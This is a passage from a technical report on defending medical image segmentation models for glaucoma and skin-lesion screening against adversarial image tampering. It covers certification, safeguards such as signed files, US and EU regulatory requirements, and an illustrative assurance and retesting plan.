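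The thyroid study reports that this method lowers accuracy and requires more computation. Accuracy falls because the model has to segment very noisy images. Even at σ = 0.25, the typical noise is 64 grey levels, which would hide the edge of many cups. Training the model on noisy images helps. Denoising the images before segmentation also helps, and the guarantee still holds because it covers any processing after the noise is added. Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, a similar defence for medical classifiers that denoises noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote.

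Computing time grows with the number of noisy copies. The software can't test every possible copy, so it has to estimate p from a sample and allow for sampling error. Keeping the chance of even one false guarantee below 0.1% across a mask of 65,536 pixels allows each pixel a risk of about 1.5 in 100 million, if the risk is divided equally. Establishing that p is at least 75% then takes at least 63 copies that all agree, and establishing that it is at least 99% takes almost 1,800.

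Most of the undecided pixels are likely to lie along the border, where small amounts of noise can change the label, and these pixels determine the clinical measurement. Suppose the guaranteed cup is 76 rows tall and six more rows at each end are undecided. The cup's height could then be anywhere from 76 to 88 rows. If the disc's height is between 117 and 123 rows, the cup-to-disc ratio is only guaranteed to be between 0.62 and 0.75. With a referral cut-off of 0.65, the certificate doesn't show whether an attacker could cancel this patient's referral. If the whole range were above 0.65, the certificate would show that no attack it covers could cancel the referral.

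A certificate also doesn't mean that the mask is correct. If the model labels a pixel wrongly in nearly every noisy copy, the method can certify the wrong label. The guarantee covers only the stated kind of change, not a different camera angle or a photograph of another mole.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

Adversarial training is the most reasonable starting point when an attacker may have the model's weights, as the insurer's employee might in the glaucoma example. It is the only one of these defences with a published curve for skin lesions that shows accuracy falling believably as ε grows. A developer would have to produce the same curve for the optic disc and cup, and report the error in the cup-to-disc ratio alongside the Dice score.

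The earlier break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues then needs a correction, because it assumed that no attack beats the hardened model. Let r be the share of attacked images that the hardened model measures correctly, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost on ordinary images. If the ordinary model fails on every attack and all errors cost the same, the two models break even at

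z = p × r / (1 − p)

With attacks on 1% of images and r = 60%, the hardened model may lose at most 0.61 percentage points, down from the earlier limit of 0.95. A Dice loss of 0.016 can't be converted directly into percentage points, so the developer has to count how many ordinary measurements move outside the agreed tolerance.

The dermatologist in the skin-lesion example has only a substitute model on which to build an attack. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage from such transferred attacks in published tests. But if the training makes ordinary measurements less consistent, it also makes cheating easier for a dermatologist who takes several photographs and chooses among them. The insurer should run the repeated-photograph test on the model with and without adversarial training before paying for the defence.

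## Safeguards and evidence to require for clinical use

A clinic or insurer can stop many attacks without changing the model. It can make the weights harder to obtain, make altered photographs detectable, and avoid basing a patient's care on a doubtful measurement. Unlike adversarial training, these safeguards don't change the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Safeguards outside the model

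| Safeguard | What the attacker loses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed image files | The chance to alter a saved photograph unnoticed | A patch on the lens, the wrong mole, a flattering choice of photograph |
| Access control | Access to stored files and files in transit | Anyone whose job is to handle the images |
| Private model weights | White-box attacks | Transfer and query attacks |
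| Limits on submissions | Most query attacks | Transfer attacks |
| A repeat photograph sent by another route | The ability to decide the result with one altered file | Someone who can alter both files |
| Comparison with earlier visits | Large, sudden changes in the measurement | Small changes, or the same change every year |
| Human review of the mask | Badly misplaced outlines | Outlines that an expert might have drawn |
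| Human reading of doubtful cases | Small shifts across the cut-off | Shifts that clear the whole doubtful range |

To sign a photograph, the camera's software computes a hash, a short code derived from every byte of the file, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The reading service checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a different hash, so the check detects a perturbation of 1/255 as reliably as one of 8/255.

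A hash alone isn't enough, since anyone who alters the photograph can compute a new one. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns makers against a similar mistake, relying on cyclic redundancy checks, which catch accidental transmission errors but don't protect against deliberate changes. The signature should also cover the patient's identity, the eye, the date and a number that the service accepts only once. Otherwise, the insurer's employee in the glaucoma example could resend last year's genuine photograph, in which the cup was smaller.

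Compressing, cropping or anonymising the photograph before it reaches the reading service also invalidates its signature. The service can avoid this by accepting only the original file and making any such changes itself. The intermediary here is the insurer, so letting it sign the new version would defeat the signature's purpose.

Clinics with older cameras can keep a hash of every photograph they send. The reading service then directly sends the clinic the hash of the file it received, and any mismatch reveals a change. Comparing every file matters because spot checks reliably find only frequent tampering. If an employee alters 1% of photographs, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered photograph, but the chance falls to 3% if the employee alters one in 10,000.

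These measures do not stop the dermatologist, who controls the camera and can submit genuine photographs. The FDA notes that cryptographic checks establish that data are intact but do not establish that they are valid.

Keeping the model's weights private prevents white-box attacks, which did far more damage than transfer attacks in the lesion benchmark. But a product that works offline, such as the Medios glaucoma software, puts a copy of the model on every phone. It also analyzes the photograph before the file passes to anyone who could alter it, so a maker may have to choose between protecting the weights and protecting the image. Analyzing the photograph on the device is safer against the insurer's employee, provided the device digitally signs its result.

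Submission limits work best when the service ties each photograph to a real appointment, because an attacker who could invent patients would escape the limit. The query attacks on thyroid scans used up to 500 submissions per clip. If a service accepts three photographs of an eye per visit, 500 submissions would take 167 visits.

The same rule can reduce cheating with unaltered photographs. Suppose a 5 mm lesion has a 20% chance of measuring above 6 mm in any one photograph, and the errors are independent. A dermatologist who submits the best of ten photographs then has an 89% chance of getting approval. If the service requires three photographs and uses the middle measurement, the chance falls to 10%. The dermatologist could still discard photographs before submitting any, so the camera should number them and the service should ask about any gaps in the numbering.

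Comparing a measurement with earlier visits takes little effort but can only detect large changes. The difference between two measurements of the same eye typically has an error of about 0.11, so an alarm set at a drop of 0.2 would miss the drop of 0.058 that is enough to cancel a referral in the glaucoma example.

Sending doubtful cases to a person makes an attack harder, and a tester can calculate by how much. Suppose the clinic refers patients with a vertical cup-to-disc ratio of 0.65 or more, and a person reads every photograph with a ratio from 0.55 up to 0.65. For an eye with an 84-row cup and a 120-row disc, the attacker has to shorten the cup by 19 rows instead of seven to avoid both referral and a human reading. The drawback is an extra reading for every healthy patient in that range. A photograph that the software can't measure should also go to a person or be retaken. If the default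 were "no referral", an attacker could cancel a referral by making the photograph unreadable.

### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Their makers must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance gives nonbinding recommendations for meeting these requirements. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* reports that the February 2026 version replaced the June 2025 one and aligned the guidance with a new quality-management regulation.

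The FDA recommends that makers treat hospital networks as "inherently hostile" and assume that an adversary can alter, drop or resend data. The insurer's employee closely matches this adversary. The FDA also recommends checking the integrity of all incoming data, in transit and in storage. A maker who follows this advice would have a strong defence against perturbations added after capture, even without running PGD.

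Makers should also analyse how one attack could harm many patients. For a cloud service that reads photographs from hundreds of clinics, that analysis should cover theft of the model or a signing key.

The FDA says makers can't determine the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, so they should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This approach suits fundus and skin images, for which no attack rate exists. The break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, by contrast, requires the share of inputs that are attacks. It can still help a buyer compare assumptions, but a maker shouldn't use a low guessed rate to dismiss a weakness that a tester can exploit easily.

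The FDA addresses adversarial examples more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It calls the threat "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to make a model err. It suggests adversarial training and strict input checks, and asks makers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. Input checks are the weaker suggestion, because a perturbed fundus photograph has normal dimensions and pixel values and looks like an ordinary picture of an eye.

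The draft's minimum security tests are fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed or unexpected files to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An adversarially perturbed photograph is a well-formed file, so fuzzing is unlikely to find one. Penetration testers try to break into the product and could include a gradient attack, but only if it is in their scope. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests without measuring how far an attacker can move a cup-to-disc ratio. The FDA also asks for an explanation of why the tests suit the model's risks, and a reviewer could request an adversarial test on that basis.

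The draft hasn't become final. In early 2026, the FDA's agenda still had the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, still described it as a draft in October. It may still matter in practice. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some that have only a USB port. Most of the firm's examples concern training data and privacy, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers routinely ask for attack curves.

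### Standards and the NIST taxonomy

Medical device makers usually manage safety risks under ISO 14971, an international standard that starts from possible harm to the patient. Two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), SW96 and TIR57, cover security risks and connect them to that safety analysis. For a glaucoma model, the manufacturer would record photograph tampering in the security file and a missed referral in the safety file.

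A newer AAMI report, CR515:2025, applies this process to machine learning. According to Hogan Lovells, it lists 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion and tampering with a model's output, and the FDA has recognised it. IEC 81001-5-1 covers the secure development and maintenance of health software more generally. These documents help a maker organise the work, but a buyer still has to ask which attacks were tested and how much each one changed the measurement.

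The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last updated in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack happens. Adversarial examples are "evasion attacks", which take place after training. In these terms, the insurer's employee makes a white-box evasion attack on the integrity of the result, and the dermatologist makes a black-box one. The taxonomy sets no pass marks. It is mainly useful here for preventing misunderstandings, such as when a vendor says "we tested for adversarial attacks" and means only poisoned training data.

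### What EU law requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It explicitly covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control them. It does not specify a value of ε or a maximum error.

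It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change a system's output. An insurer's employee who alters photographs without permission probably fits that description. It is less clear how far the duty covers a dermatologist who alters them, because a dermatologist is an authorised user. A buyer concerned about this case should cover it in the contract.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security, and to state the IT security measures the device needs. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an outside assessor) must review it. The need for this review is also one of the conditions that make an AI device high-risk under the AI Act.

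Device makers had hoped to avoid the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) argues that the MDR already has the structure to deal with many AI risks through targeted guidance. That may be true of AI risks in general, but the MDR has no explicit duty to deal with adversarial attacks, and Article 15 of the AI Act gives buyers one. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the political agreement of 7 May 2026 exempted industrial AI but left medical technology under the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reads the agreement the same way.

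Under the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date was 2 August 2027, although some summaries give August 2026, the Act's general date. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal to remove medical AI from the high-risk rules, so makers should keep checking whether these duties will still apply to their devices.

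Broadly, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market by the deadline only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A clinic that buys a glaucoma product in 2027 therefore can't assume that Article 15 will ever apply to it. The rule could also discourage a maker from hardening an old model against attacks, if authorities would count the new version as a significant change.

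### What public documents tell a buyer

Public summaries of authorised devices are a poor source of adversarial test results. In its draft, the FDA recommends that these summaries describe the type of model, the development and test data, the statistical confidence of the output and the plans for updates, but it does not list security tests. A maker could run a thorough attack test and submit the results to the FDA without including them in the summary, so their absence is not evidence that the device went untested.

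There may be no US summary for glaucoma, since the US authorisations that Ong and colleagues found cover only diabetic retinopathy. In Europe, the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which usually excludes screening software.

A buyer has to ask the maker directly for evidence of adversarial robustness. The FDA recommends that a penetration test report include the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. A buyer can request the same details for an adversarial test, along with the attack's loss functions, number of steps and perturbation budget, and the resulting error in the clinical measurement. Neither a general claim of robustness nor a Dice score under one-step FGSM is sufficient evidence.

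### A worked assurance argument for a disc and cup model

An assurance argument consists of a claim about a product, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. The example below continues the glaucoma case, with the same referral cut-off of 0.65. A specialist reads photographs with values from 0.55 up to the cut-off. A clinician also reviews each photograph with its mask before the patient leaves the screening programme.

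The claim is that altering photographs in transit can't block more than 2% of warranted referrals, even if the signature check fails. The assumed attacker is the insurer's employee, who has the model's weights, knows every safeguard and can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The claim doesn't cover changes made at the camera or to the final report.

The pass marks below are illustrative and do not come from any regulator or standard. A real programme would have to set its own based on the harm that a missed referral causes.

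| Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, for each camera separately | Average error in the ratio of at most 0.06 |
| Two photographs of the same eye on the same day | At least 95% of pairs within 0.10 of each other |
| Shuffled perturbations at 4/255 | Average change in the ratio of at most 0.02 |
| Adaptive white-box attack at 4/255, run on saved files through the whole system | Ratio falls by less than 0.10 in at least 95% of eyes |
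| Clinician review of masks whose ratio fell by 0.10 or more | At least 60% corrected to within 0.05 of the reference ratio |
| Altered, unsigned, resent and wrongly labelled files, tried by every upload route | All rejected |

The limit of 0.06 on ordinary error is between the published averages of 0.048 and 0.077 for the two models discussed earlier. The FDA suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and recommends reporting results by camera brand. It also says devices that estimate a defined measurement may need a repeatability study, which the paired photographs provide.

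The 0.10 limit on the attack comes from the specialist's reading range. If the model measures an eye at 0.65 or above, the attack must lower that measurement by more than 0.10 to bring it below 0.55, where the eye is neither referred nor read by a specialist. If the attack does this in 5% of these eyes and the clinician corrects 60% of the affected masks, 2% of referrals are lost. This assumes that each correction restores the referral or sends the case to a specialist, which the clinician test should confirm.

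The number of eyes tested matters as much as the percentage of attacks that succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds in fewer than 5% of eyes, a test on 300 eyes can allow no more than eight successful attacks. All 300 eyes must have a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.65 or above in both the reference masks and the model's unaltered output. REFUGE has only 120 eyes with glaucoma, and a test of that size could allow only one successful attack, so a manufacturer will probably need its own photographs.

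An ordinary U-Net would probably fail the attack test, though a hardened one might pass. If the model fails, the maker can widen the specialist's range, improve the training, or drop the words "even if the signature check fails" from the claim. With those words removed, the claim depends entirely on the signing keys and the upload software. A buyer may accept that, but the dependence should be stated openly in the argument.

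Some risk remains even if every test passes. Someone could steal a camera's signing key and use a perturbation larger than 4/255. An employee of the reading service could change the result without altering the photograph. Follow-up is more vulnerable than screening, because a drop of less than 0.10 can hide real progression in an eye that the specialist has no reason to see.

### Monitoring and retesting

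Monitoring the referral rate is useful but can't detect selective tampering. Suppose a clinic sends 400 photographs a month and normally refers 10% of them. Chance alone will usually produce between 28 and 52 referrals, so a drop caused by an employee cancelling five referrals a month would look like normal variation.

The service should record every failed signature check and compare file hashes with the clinic's. It should also have a specialist outline a random sample of photographs from patients it didn't refer, before seeing the model's masks. Logs should include the original file and the model version, because an investigator can't reconstruct an attack from the ratio alone.

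In its draft, the FDA recommends monitoring for changes in patients, shifts in the input images and corruption of data on the way to the model. But it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in submissions for devices that reach the US market by showing equivalence to an existing product. A buyer who wants a plan should require it in the contract.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model weights, including routine retraining | Every test of the model and the clinician review |
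| New camera, lens or camera software | Accuracy and repeatability, then the attack |
| New resizing, cropping or compression | Accuracy and the attack on saved files |
| New referral cut-off or specialist range | The count of lost referrals |
| Stolen signing key | Key replacement and all file checks |
| Stronger published attack | The attack and the clinician review |
| A year without any of these | The attack and the file checks |

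The annual test follows the FDA's recommendation to repeat security testing at regular intervals that match the risk, such as once a year. A leak of the model's weights would not require a new attack test here, because the threat model already assumes the attacker has them. It would matter a great deal for the dermatologist, whose threat model assumes the weights are secret.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on changes that a maker agrees with the agency in advance. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A sensible plan for a disc and cup model would require new weights to pass the attack test before release. Otherwise, retraining on photographs from a new camera could improve ordinary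 accuracy and undo the hardening without anyone noticing.

### When no clinician reads the image

Without the clinician to correct 60% of the errors, the same model would lose 5% of referrals under attack instead of 2%. For the original claim to hold, the model alone has to keep the attack's success rate below 2%. In a test on 300 eyes, that allows one successful attack instead of eight.

The evidence required also changes when software works without a clinician. For software that assists a clinician, the FDA says the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. Without a clinician, the main evidence is the model's standalone performance. The FDA also warns that people are less likely to notice declining performance in a highly automated process. An attack on a few photographs would be even harder to notice, so the specialist's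 review of a random sample becomes the main way to find a missed patient.

US regulators may come to treat a device's autonomy as a risk factor in its own right. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA paper that rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The FDA paper covers only generative AI and does not commit the agency to any policy, but the same two criteria apply to a network that measures an optic cup.

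In the autonomous version, the service should reject any photograph without a valid signature. A second model of a different design should also measure each eye, and if the two measurements differ by more than, say, 0.10, the photograph should go to a specialist. The tester then has to attack both models together. A person still needs to review measurements from 0.55 to 0.65, but can do so remotely. If 15% of patients fall in that range, a programme that screens 10,000 people a year has to pay for 1,500 specialist readings. A programme that can't afford them could refer every patient in the range, but it shouldn't clear those patients automatically and keep the same claim.
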